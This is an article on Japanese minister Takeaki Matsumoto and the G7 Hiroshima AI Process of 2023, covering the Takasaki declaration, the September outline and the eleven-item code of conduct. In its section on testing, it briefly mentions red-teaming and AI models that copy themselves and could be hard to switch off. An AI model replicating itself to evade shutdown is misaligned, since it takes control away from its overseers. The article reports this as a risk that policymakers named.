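# Takeaki Matsumoto and Japan's G7 Hiroshima AI Process

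## Matsumoto's career and the Takasaki ministers' meeting of April 2023

Takeaki Matsumoto (松本剛明, 25 April 1959 – 27 July 2026) was a Japanese politician who served twice as Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, from November 2022 to September 2023 and from December 2023 to October 2024. During his first term, Japan chaired the Group of Seven (G7), which began the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on how to govern generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request). The talks led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. In April 2023, before the talks began, Matsumoto co-chaired a ministers' meeting in Takasaki, and that September he chaired the ministers' meeting that drafted an outline of the code. His successor, Junji Suzuki, was in office when the G7 adopted the code.

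The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The member countries take turns chairing the group for a year. The chair hosts the leaders' summit and related ministers' meetings, and has the most influence over their agendas. G7 declarations are political promises that create no legal duties for governments or companies.

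Matsumoto's great-great-grandfather was Hirobumi Ito, Japan's first prime minister, and his father, Juro Matsumoto, headed the Defense Agency, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Japan Foreign Min. Takeaki Matsumoto Dies at 67* (2026). The official profile by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *MATSUMOTO Takeaki*, gives the dates of his career. He took a law degree at the University of Tokyo in 1982, joined the Industrial Bank of Japan, and became his father's special assistant at the Defense Agency in 1989. In 2000 he won a seat in the House of Representatives, the lower chamber of Japan's parliament (the Diet), for the Democratic Party of Japan. He ran the party's policy committee from 2005. In March 2011 he became foreign minister when Seiji Maehara resigned over political donations from a foreign resident, and he held the post for six months. He left the party in 2015 because he opposed its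 cooperation with the Communists, and in 2017 he joined the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the post-war period. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, kept him from standing in the election of February 2026. He died of it that July, after nine terms in the house.

### Why a communications minister handled AI

Matsumoto's earlier career had no apparent connection to AI, which became part of his work when he took over the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The ministry is responsible for telecommunications and broadcasting, as well as local government, elections, firefighting, the post and official statistics. *2023 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting* (Matsumoto, 2023), published about a month after ChatGPT's release, covered these duties in turn and mentioned AI once, in a list of research fields with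 quantum communication and space development. For the G7, he then had in mind the flow of data across borders and an open internet.

MIC nevertheless had more experience with AI policy than the greeting suggests. In April 2016, the last time Japan had chaired the G7 before 2023, the MIC minister at the time proposed common guidelines for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu. The ministry's policy institute then set up an expert conference, which produced draft development guidelines "for international discussion" in July 2017 and guidelines for the use of AI in August 2019. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a survey of international AI rule-making for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, traces this sequence. It also covers a parallel effort at the Cabinet Office, which produced "human-centred" AI principles in March 2019. Japan took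 these principles to the G20, a larger group that includes China and India.

All of these texts are soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that describe expected conduct but carry no legal penalty. Japan had used soft law for AI from the start, and so had the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, which adopted its own AI principles in 2019. At Takasaki, the ministers said the 2016 discussion had helped "pave the way" for the OECD principles. This is the G7's account of its own influence, in a text that Japan played a large part in writing, but the order of events is consistent with it.

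### Spring 2023

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It reached 100 million users in less than three months, as the South China Morning Post's *G7 agree to pursue 'responsible AI' amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use* noted. At the end of March 2023, the data protection authority in Italy, a G7 member, temporarily banned ChatGPT because it suspected OpenAI of collecting personal data illegally. Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, was, if anything, encouraging the chatbot's use.

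On Friday 7 April, Matsumoto told a news conference that Japan wanted to lead the G7 discussion so that "analysis and verification can proceed under an international framework", The Japan Times reported. He raised concerns about the effect on society if people abuse AI and about the collection of personal data, which was also Italy's complaint. He spoke cautiously of studying the technology together, and proposed no laws or limits. Taro Kono, the digital minister, said separately the same day that he hoped the G7 would send "a unified message".

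Yasutoshi Nishimura, who headed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), was more definite about what he did not want. On 21 April, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), he listed privacy, copyright and leaks of confidential information as risks of generative AI. He said METI hoped for flexible rules that drew on private-sector knowledge "rather than uniformly imposing prior controls", and hoped to lead the meeting "on these lines". On 28 April, the eve of the meeting, he told reporters that he wanted a consensus on agile governance "instead of across-the-board, ex-ante regulation", according to METI's transcript.

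The European Union, by contrast, was planning hard law, with obligations that regulators could enforce. Its lawmakers reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act on 27 April. Under the rules then being discussed, companies could offer AI for uses that posed a high risk to human rights, such as hiring, education or medical care, only if it met set standards, according to a Nikkei report republished by KrASIA. Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT on 28 April, the day before the ministers met.

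### Who led what at Takasaki

The Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting took place on 29 and 30 April 2023 in Takasaki, about 100 kilometres northwest of Tokyo. Matsumoto, Kono and Nishimura chaired it together. India, Indonesia and Ukraine attended as guests, along with the OECD, the United Nations, the World Bank and other organisations. The United States sent an ambassador at large, Nathaniel Fick, instead of a minister, and Canada sent an associate deputy minister, Francis Bilodeau.

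The meeting had six themes: cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, AI, and competition in digital markets. The three hosts seem to have divided them by ministry. Kono had data flows, and in his *April 30th Press Conference* he spent nearly all his time on "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese proposal for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security, and on the new international body that would work on it. He brought up generative AI near the end, mainly as a further reason to care about data. Nishimura opened the discussion of emerging technologies, according to METI's *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023).

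The co-hosts did not name the chair of the AI session in their releases. Indirect but fairly good evidence suggests that it was Matsumoto. In a message on the meeting's website, Matsumoto (2023) listed all six themes but explained only infrastructure, internet governance and AI. On 24 April, at the first meeting of a new government team on AI strategy, MIC officials briefed the other ministries on AI's place in the Takasaki agenda. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of that 25-minute meeting, record the briefing in a single sentence.

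### What the ministers agreed on AI

The G7 (2023) declaration has 59 paragraphs, ten of which (39 to 48) deal with AI. In the first four, the ministers recalled the 2016 discussion, reaffirmed the OECD principles, called for technical standards, and opposed the use of AI to undermine democratic values or suppress free expression. In paragraph 44 they promised to help small companies, universities and others take part in writing standards. In paragraph 46 they said that AI rules should suit the setting in which people use a system, including its social and cultural circumstances.

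The substance is in four of the ten paragraphs. In paragraph 43 the ministers stressed interoperability between national frameworks and accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". In paragraph 45 they held that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based", meaning stricter where a use of AI could do more harm. Paragraph 47 sets out the plan for further talks on generative AI, and in paragraph 48 the ministers endorsed an action plan, which forms the fifth annex. The harms they considered were already familiar from the internet and concerned privacy, copyright, disinformation and censorship. None of the ten paragraphs puts a duty on companies that build AI or deals with what a very capable system might do outside human control.

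Interoperability was an important term at Takasaki and afterwards. Engineers use it for devices that work together although different companies made them. In AI policy it means making different countries' rules work together without making them identical. If the Japanese and European frameworks are interoperable, for example, and a company has its system audited for bias in Japan, a European regulator can make some use of that audit, even though European law requires more. *AI for Good*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, makes the usual economic argument that interoperability reduces complexity and cost for organisations working in several countries.

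The action plan in Annex 5 is meant to put the idea into practice, but it is thin. The G7 ministers resolved to make people aware of international work on AI standards, help them take part in it, and encourage the adoption of the results. They would try to hold a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They welcomed joint work on ways to measure trustworthiness with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts that dates from 2020. They also hoped to persuade developing countries to adopt the OECD principles. The plan has no deadlines or budget and leaves open which government would organise the workshop.

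The "five principles" in much of the press coverage come from another part of the declaration, paragraph 34, which falls under emerging technologies, Nishimura's theme. They are the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of the opportunities of innovation. KrASIA and the South China Morning Post reasonably presented them as principles for AI and other new technologies. METI calls them the "five principles of agile governance". Agile governance means that governments revise rules continually as a technology changes, with companies and citizens involved, rather than fix them in advance.

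The English and Japanese texts differ slightly on how far the others agreed to that idea. In the English, the ministers acknowledged the need for "a possible common approach" to such governance. The Japanese text, the G7's *閣僚宣言* (2023), omits the word "possible". Paragraph 48 differs in a similar way. The English describes the action plan as one for interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", such as standards and audits, while the Japanese adds that it promotes the interoperability of AI governance as a whole. A Japanese reader could conclude that the meeting had settled more than the English wording supports.

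### Where they disagreed

The mid-April draft had been more ambitious. G7 members would aim for coherent governance of AI and share technology and evaluation criteria, according to Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), a story from the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, which had obtained the text. As late as the first day of the meeting, the Nikkei report in KrASIA described the ministers as agreeing to a plan for uniform international standards to assess the risks of AI, and said the final statement was expected to call for human supervision of AI. The statement's AI paragraphs include neither the plan for standards nor the call for human supervision.

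The Yomiuri attributed this to European objections in a second article, which Asia News Network (2023) carried on 2 May. The drafters had considered a phrase about evaluating AI models under common standards but dropped it. Unnamed sources told the paper that the European side "strongly resisted" the aim of consistent rules. Europe apparently feared that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would lower any common rule to their own level and leave it unable to enforce a stricter one. The EU wanted to treat intergovernmental talks on AI rules as a "long-term goal". Japan then proposed "interoperability", which the ministers accepted.

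This account relies on anonymous sources and one newspaper's interpretation of European motives, but the published text supports the main part of it. The draft had included shared criteria as an aim, while paragraph 43 includes only the observation that standards and similar tools "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". Japan already had the basis for its compromise before the meeting, when Matsumoto wrote in a message of promoting interoperability for AI governance "which varies by country and region". Because the position his ministry brought to Takasaki assumed that the rules would differ, it was easy for the Europeans to accept.

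The declaration had wording that suited both camps. "Risk-based" was the EU's own description of its AI Act, and Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, told Reuters that the outcome showed "that we are definitely not alone in this" (*G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). But the same sentence of paragraph 45 also has regulation preserving "an open and enabling environment" for AI development, which is closer to how Tokyo and Washington talked. Nishimura got the word "agile" into paragraph 34, but the declaration did not include the other half of what he had asked for, a statement against regulating in advance. The declaration left the EU free to proceed with the AI Act as planned and Japan free to continue with guidelines.

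### The agreement to keep talking

With common rules no longer under consideration, the most consequential paragraph on AI was paragraph 47, although it settled no questions of substance. In it, the ministers recognised a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term" and planned further G7 discussions. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation including manipulation by foreign states, and responsible use. The OECD would supply analysis and the Global Partnership on AI would run practical projects.

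The declaration gives no date for these talks, but the ministry wrote in its own summary, MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), that they would happen "as soon as possible". After the first day, Matsumoto had spoken in general terms of having shared policies for promoting the development and use of AI. At the press conference after the meeting he was more direct: "It's urgent to discuss generative AI, which is developing rapidly." Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders told their ministers to start those discussions within the year, on the same five topics, and named them the Hiroshima AI Process, according to MIC's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*.

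## From the Hiroshima summit to the September 2023 ministers' statement

The G7 leaders discussed AI over lunch on 19 May 2023, the first day of the Hiroshima summit, in a session of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy, supply chains and trade. They issued their communiqué the next day. Paragraph 38 covers digital technology, from the metaverse to the protection of children online. On generative AI, the leaders told the ministers responsible to establish the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, "in an inclusive manner" and in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. As at Takasaki, they looked to the OECD for analysis and to the Global Partnership for practical projects.

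The leaders suggested the same five topics as the Takasaki declaration, from governance and copyright to responsible use, with one change of emphasis. The ministers had treated foreign manipulation as one case of disinformation, but the leaders made it the main topic and listed disinformation under it. The leaders also wanted to take stock of generative AI "immediately", where the ministers had written "in the near term". But paragraph 38 mandated only discussions. It does not mention a code of conduct or principles for AI companies, both of which entered the process over the summer.

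The deadline is ambiguous in the English text, under which the ministers are to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The date could apply to either the process or the discussions. In the Japanese translation, the ministers are to establish the process within the year. The Japanese government's summary of the lunch is stricter, saying that ministers are to discuss the subject promptly and report results within the year.

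At a regular press conference the week after the summit, Matsumoto announced that G7 officials would hold their first working-level meeting on 30 May. They would consider intellectual property, disinformation and how to govern AI, with input from the OECD, and hoped to have suggestions for heads of state by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. Reuters did not report any proposal from Matsumoto for binding rules, despite the word "regulation" in the headline.

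### Preparing Japan's position

Matsumoto had set out his general view shortly before the summit, on 11 May, when the government's AI Strategy Council first met. The council is a panel of experts from universities, business and law, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Ministers attend its meetings, and the Cabinet Office (内閣府) publishes summaries that attribute their remarks by name. The first summary, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), includes a written statement in which Matsumoto said that it is important with any new technology to promote its development, encourage its use and regulate it appropriately. He did not specify what appropriate regulation would be.

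The experts at that meeting were more specific but disagreed. One wanted Japan to address the risks through soft law as far as possible, and to look first at what existing statutes could handle. Another thought that debating whether to have hard law was becoming unproductive, because reasonable rules against serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could make business more predictable. Fumio Kishida, the prime minister, said every country was looking for a balance between promoting AI and regulating it.

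The working group met on 30 May as planned. Its members were the officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting for each government. 総務省's *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), ministry slides dated 28 June, describes the group's plan of work. The members would answer a questionnaire, sort the answers into issues, and then negotiate a draft that Japan would write. The ministers would meet once the draft was ready.

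Matsumoto described the first steps to the council on 26 June. Japan had given the other governments a summary of the council's list of issues as a foundation for the G7 talks, and had then sent them the questionnaire, which asked for their views on generative AI. Japan also had to answer it, and he asked the experts for help with the reply, according to 内閣府's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Japan was also going to write the first draft. These roles gave it a good deal of influence over what the group would discuss, though not necessarily over what the other governments would accept.

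At the same meeting, Matsumoto said he wanted to start by using a new technology. His ministry would try generative AI on tasks that involved no confidential information, such as writing up the minutes of public meetings. A council member commenting on domestic guidelines worried that Japan's leaning towards using AI could make it harder to coordinate with other countries.

The government did not publish its draft answers to the questionnaire. On 12 July, ministry officials heard a report on the working group's second meeting and exchanged views on Japan's stance, but the Cabinet Office's summary, *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), lists only the topics discussed.

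Matsumoto's fullest statement of the plan came at the council's meeting on 4 August. As 内閣府's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records, he told the experts that the G7 members had agreed on a timetable:

- an online ministers' meeting around September, with an interim report
- an online meeting of the leaders in the autumn
- a high-level session on 9 October at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, a UN conference, to hear from companies and from countries outside the G7
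- a second ministers' meeting, and a report to the leaders before the end of the year

Matsumoto also said he wanted the experts to help identify which items should become common principles, and he connected this with the global interoperability of AI governance. In April, interoperability had been the compromise that let the G7 avoid common rules. By August, he was treating a list of shared principles as the way to achieve interoperability, since governments could agree on the same principles and still choose how to apply them.

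The paper presented to the council that day outlined the interim results Japan hoped for. The government withheld both the paper and the experts' comments on it. The consultancy Access Partnership, in a short *Access Alert* note on Japan's published plans, expected the September report to include a draft code of conduct. The code would cover companies' basic responsibilities, disclosure and the management of content, and would distinguish between developers, providers and users of AI. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser in charge of AI strategy, told the council that Japan would turn the discussion into a formal proposal and might need to be flexible in the negotiations.

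### One hour on 7 September

Matsumoto chaired the ministers' video meeting on Thursday 7 September 2023, from 8 to 9 p.m. Japan time. The seven countries, the European Union, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI took part, according to a one-page summary by the Cabinet Office of Japan. The ten delegations had about six minutes each, so officials must have settled nearly all of the text beforehand. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' press release, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), calls the outcome "mid-term results".

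The ministers first welcomed an OECD report. The OECD secretariat had compiled it in July and August from members' answers to Japan's questionnaire, adding a short account of how generative AI had developed over time and across countries. The abstract of the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

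Disinformation was the risk that most worried the G7 ministers, and privacy came third, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Canadian parliamentarians on 25 October, according to openparliament.ca (2023). In testimony that autumn on openparliament.ca, he also listed copyright among the top three, followed by bias and discrimination. Dufresne had a professional interest in privacy ranking high, but the ministers' statement names the same concerns, without ranking them, and adds transparency, security and safety. The opportunities it takes from the report are higher productivity, innovation and new businesses, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The survey covered only seven countries and the EU, and it shows what concerned governments that spring, not how likely or serious each harm was.

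The ministers' main decision was to address AI developers first, because the technology was improving so quickly. In the statement, the G7 (2023) ministers accept that everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI shares responsibility for its risks and will need principles, but they call a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". Developers here are organisations that build advanced AI systems, including generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that companies train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The ministers would present the G7 leaders with principles and a code for these organisations. They would write the principles for all AI actors by the end of the year, as part of a comprehensive policy framework that they could later update.

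This went considerably further than the Takasaki text, whose AI paragraphs put no duty on the companies that build AI. Paragraph 13 kept the April compromise, allowing each jurisdiction to apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. The EU could therefore accept the text without weakening its AI Act, and Japan could do so without passing a law.

### The ten items

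The ministers did not have a code to adopt that evening. They had an outline of the principles on which they would base one, a list of ten items that the principles "could include". It asks developers to do the following:

- **(a) Safety before release.** Take appropriate safety measures and consider the risks to society before putting a system on the market or deploying it in some other way.
- **(b) Vulnerabilities after release.** Try to find and reduce weaknesses that come to light once people are using the system.
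- **(c) Public reporting.** Publish what a model can do, where it falls short, and which uses are suitable or unsuitable.
- **(d) Information sharing.** Work towards exchanging information responsibly with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
- **(e) Risk management.** Draw up and disclose plans for managing and reducing risks, including policies on privacy and on the organisation's own governance of AI.
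- **(f) Security.** Invest in strong protection against both outside attackers and insiders, such as an employee who might steal a model.
- **(g) Marking AI content.** Develop and deploy ways for users to recognise AI-generated material, such as watermarks, which are signals embedded in an image, recording or text.
- **(h) Research on risks.** Give priority to research that reduces social, environmental and safety risks, and to investment in the remedies.
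- **(i) Global challenges.** Give priority to building systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
- **(j) Technical standards.** Help develop internationally recognised standards and bring systems into line with them.

Some items are easier for an outsider to check than others. A company that follows (c) or (e) has to publish documents, which others can read and criticise. It is much harder to tell whether a company has given "priority" to research on risks, or whether its safety measures were "appropriate", because the outline defines neither word. The outline also does not specify tests that a system must pass, or a level of risk at which a developer should hold it back.

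The ten items also differ from the leaders' five topics. The ministers added several on the safety and security of AI systems and left out intellectual property. They wrote only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection as part of the principles, and the finished code has an eleventh item on both.

American policy probably explains some of this. The White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies in July, and Sanae Takaichi, Japan's science and technology minister, mentioned them to the council on 4 August as a sign of how fast other countries were moving. Items (c), (d), (f), (g), (h) and (i) follow those commitments closely, in places almost word for word. Murai said on 8 September that the G7 had agreed the outline on the basis of Japan's proposal. Japan may have borrowed from the American text, or the United States may have brought its wording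 into the negotiations. Either would be consistent with Murai's account, but the Japanese government did not publish its proposal, which would show where the wording came from.

In the last part of the statement, the ministers planned joint projects with the OECD, the Global Partnership and UNESCO. Their main example was research into the best available techniques for identifying AI-generated disinformation, including material that foreign states spread. The idea came from the members' answers in the OECD report, where disinformation had ranked first. The ministers also welcomed a "Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI", due to start later that year. The statement includes no budget for these projects.

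### Matsumoto's account and his departure

Matsumoto reported to the AI Strategy Council the next day. 内閣府's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that he thought it significant that the ministers had listed detailed items "to some extent", and expected that basing the principles and the code on them would help secure interoperability. He also believed the ministers shared a sense that the G7, as a group of democracies, should reach a firm conclusion together so that the rules could spread to other countries. His ministry and METI were merging their existing AI guidelines for businesses into one document. He wanted the drafters to consider how the Japanese wording would sound in English, which was sensible because the two versions had differed at Takasaki.

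The experts mostly praised the result, but one raised a question the statement had not addressed, which was who would monitor whether companies followed a code of conduct written by governments. The same member said that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member countries than the EU, was drafting an AI treaty and debating whether each country would need an independent supervisory body. Murai replied in general terms that the government would examine ways to secure compliance with its domestic guidelines, but he did not say how the G7 would secure compliance with the international code.

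Junji Suzuki replaced Matsumoto as minister on 13 September, when Kishida reshuffled his cabinet six days after the ministers' meeting. Suzuki represented Japan in the next round of talks, when the guidelines for developers were still a draft, according to Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines*.

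## The guiding principles, the code of conduct and the policy framework, October to December 2023

Junji Suzuki succeeded Takeaki Matsumoto as Japan's Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications in mid-September 2023, before the G7 completed the main texts of the Hiroshima AI Process. By then, the ten-item outline was already public and the timetable was largely settled. On 9 October, during the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, the G7 governments agreed on draft principles for public comment, according to slides that the G7 chair's ministry produced in December. Ten days later, Asia News Network carried a report that the governments had agreed in principle on eleven items, including one on copyright.

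On 30 October, the leaders published a set of principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In an accompanying statement (G7, 2023), they welcomed both and called on developers to commit to the code. The leaders also told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework and a work plan by the end of the year. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, and the United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November.

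The ministers met by video on the evening of 1 December. Suzuki chaired the session on AI, and Taro Kono, the digital minister, chaired another on data flows, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The ministers agreed the Comprehensive Policy Framework and the work plan. The leaders endorsed both on 6 December in their *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), most of which concerns Ukraine, the Middle East and the world economy.

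### How the principles and the Code fit together

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have the same eleven headings, except for a small difference in the fifth. Under each heading, the principles state a general aim and explain it briefly, while the Code usually gives more detail about what a developer should do. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, by two ministry officials (Teramura and Iida, 2025), describes the Code as the specific measures for putting each principle into practice.

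Both texts, for example, cover the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission. The principles mention operational security and access controls. Under the Code, developers should also store the weights in a secure environment that few people can enter, run a programme to detect insider threats, and review their security regularly.

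The principles are stricter than the Code in some places. Under the eleventh principle, organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but in the Code transparency is one of several measures they "could" take, and that sentence omits the word "datasets". The principles also rule out systems that "enable" criminal misuse, where the Code has "promote". A system can enable a crime without its maker promoting it, so the Code's wording covers less. These differences may come from hurried drafting rather than policy, since the principles still contain a promise to write the code of conduct, which came out on the same day.

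That passage on criminal misuse is the closest either text comes to a prohibition. Under it, developers should not build or release systems in ways that undermine democratic values, are particularly harmful to people or communities, facilitate terrorism, or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable" but has no procedure for deciding when a developer has engaged in it.

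### Testing for dangers

Under the Code's first and longest action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test the system at several points, especially before release, in secure environments and with both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful so that its developer can fix the weakness. Developers should also document their tests and try to make their data, processes and decisions traceable.

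The Code then lists seven kinds of danger to which developers should pay attention "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to design, acquire or use, including for groups other than states
- cyberattack, where a system could help someone find and exploit flaws in software
- harm to health or safety, for example from a system that controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure
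- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to society, individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

Because cyber skills also help defenders, the Code says that a developer might reasonably include them in a system. It covers self-replication in a single line. A model that could copy itself to other computers might be hard for its developer to switch off, but the Code includes no test for this ability and no instruction on what to do if a model has it.

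The Takasaki declaration and the September outline do not mention weapons or self-replicating models. The new list brought the process closer to American policy. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies had promised red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and security concerns such as biological and cyber threats. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the Japan-based legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) list that promise as the American counterpart of the Code's first action.

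### The other ten actions

After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and address what they find (action 2). The G7 encourages them to let outsiders help, for instance by paying bounties to people who report flaws responsibly, and to keep records of reported incidents.

Actions 3 and 4 cover disclosure and information sharing. For every significant new release, developers should publish a transparency report that deployers and users can understand. It should include details of the safety evaluations, the results of red-teaming, the system's abilities and important limitations, and its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness. Developers should also share information with one another, governments, civil society and academics, including on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should respect intellectual property rights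 when they do so, which gives companies a possible reason to withhold some information.

Under action 5, on governance, developers should adopt and disclose risk management policies, keep them up to date and train their staff to follow them. Their privacy policies should cover personal data, user prompts and system outputs. Action 6 covers the security measures for model weights, physical protection and a process for managing vulnerabilities.

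Under action 7, on content labelling, developers should attach provenance data, a record of where content came from, to the material their systems produce, where technically feasible. The record should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer a tool that lets people check whether a particular image or text came from their system. The G7 encourages labels or disclaimers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

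Actions 8 to 10 concern research and standards. Developers should give priority to research on reducing risks, including work to protect children and vulnerable groups, and to systems that help with climate change, health and education. They should also support digital literacy and contribute to international technical standards. Like the September outline, the Code does not specify how much money or work is enough.

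Under action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to keep their systems from revealing confidential information. It also encourages safeguards for privacy and copyrighted content. People already disagreed in 2023 about whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books or pictures without permission. The Code leaves that question to national law, with which organisations "should also comply".

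### What changed after September

Ten of the eleven headings come from the outline that the ministers approved under Matsumoto in September. The negotiators made several of them firmer. Under the outline, developers were to "endeavor" to find vulnerabilities after release. The Code omits "endeavor" and adds incidents and patterns of misuse to what developers should find. Safety measures that had applied before release now apply throughout a system's life, and developers should now implement their risk policies as well as write and disclose them. Security measures now include physical security, and information sharing now includes incident reports.

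Other changes weakened the text. The Code added "where technically feasible" to the outline's heading on labelling and "where appropriate" to the one on technical standards. In September, the ministers had wanted public reports "ensuring sufficient transparency", but in the Code the reports are only "to support ensuring" it. The heading on research no longer mentions environmental risks, although the explanation below it does. The eleventh action, on data, privacy and intellectual property, is the only new heading.

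Most of the new material is in the explanations, which the outline did not have. The G7 had therefore settled the subjects of the Code by the time Matsumoto left, but published the practical detail and the list of dangers under Suzuki. The Yomiuri Shimbun report *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (Asia News Network, 2023) credits the initiative to the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and its coordination across ministries to his adviser Hideki Murai. It names Suzuki as chair and does not mention Matsumoto.

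### The twelfth principle and the December framework

The October texts were mainly for developers. On 1 December the ministers published the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which also covers the many more organisations that build products on someone else's model or use one. The eleven principles apply to all these actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", since only a developer can carry out some of them, such as protecting model weights.

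The twelfth principle is to promote the trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI. People and organisations should improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, that of others, including of how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. The Code has no matching action. The October principles remained in force unchanged, so two versions now exist, one with eleven principles and one with twelve.

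The Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts: the OECD's September report on generative AI, both versions of the Guiding Principles, the Code, and project-based cooperation. Only the principles for all actors and the section on projects were new. The main project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which was to test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers also expected projects to evaluate ways of labelling AI content and tracing its origin, some with support from a planned Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI. They listed two existing initiatives among some members: one between the United States and the EU, and a partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on AI for development.

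The work plan covered 2024, when Italy would chair the G7. The ministers intended to seek support from more governments, persuade more developers to commit to the Code, and continue the joint projects (G7, 2023). They would also set up a website listing the organisations that had committed. The plan set no targets for the number of countries or companies.

The ministers and the leaders called the framework the "first successful international framework" of its kind. It was too early to judge its success, because hardly anyone had had time to apply it. The claim to be first is easier to defend if it means the first to combine principles with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's 2019 principles covered AI in general. At the British summit in November, 29 countries and regions, including China, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but it did not come with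 a code of conduct.

### What the Code leaves out

The Code has no threshold for deciding which systems it covers. The drafters define advanced AI systems circularly, as "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably wanted a definition flexible enough to keep up with the technology. But a company with a mid-sized model cannot tell from this wording whether the Code applies to it. Like the outline, the Code has no level of risk at which a developer should delay or cancel a release. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and in practice each developer judges what is reasonable.

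The Code also has no deadlines. A developer should publish a report on a significant new release, but could do so months later without breaking any rule. There is no time limit for reporting an incident either. No body inspects developers or decides whether one has broken the Code, and there are no penalties.

In September, a member of Japan's AI Strategy Council had asked who would monitor companies. In the Code, the G7 governments promised to work with the OECD and others to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms", but in the next sentence they wrote more cautiously of mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". They eventually settled on a public questionnaire, the OECD's reporting framework, which opened in February 2025.

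The lack of enforcement fits the compromise that the ministers had made at Takasaki. Under the Code, different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". The Code omits the examples given in the September statement, which ranged from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments. The ministers on 1 December and the leaders on 6 December repeated that policy instruments may vary across the G7. The Code is also meant as a provisional guide for developers while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

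### Reactions

The European Commission said in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that the two texts would complement the binding rules of the AI Act, which European legislators were still finalising. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called on developers to sign and implement the Code "as soon as possible". The Commission risked little by supporting the Code, because it did not limit what the EU could require by law.

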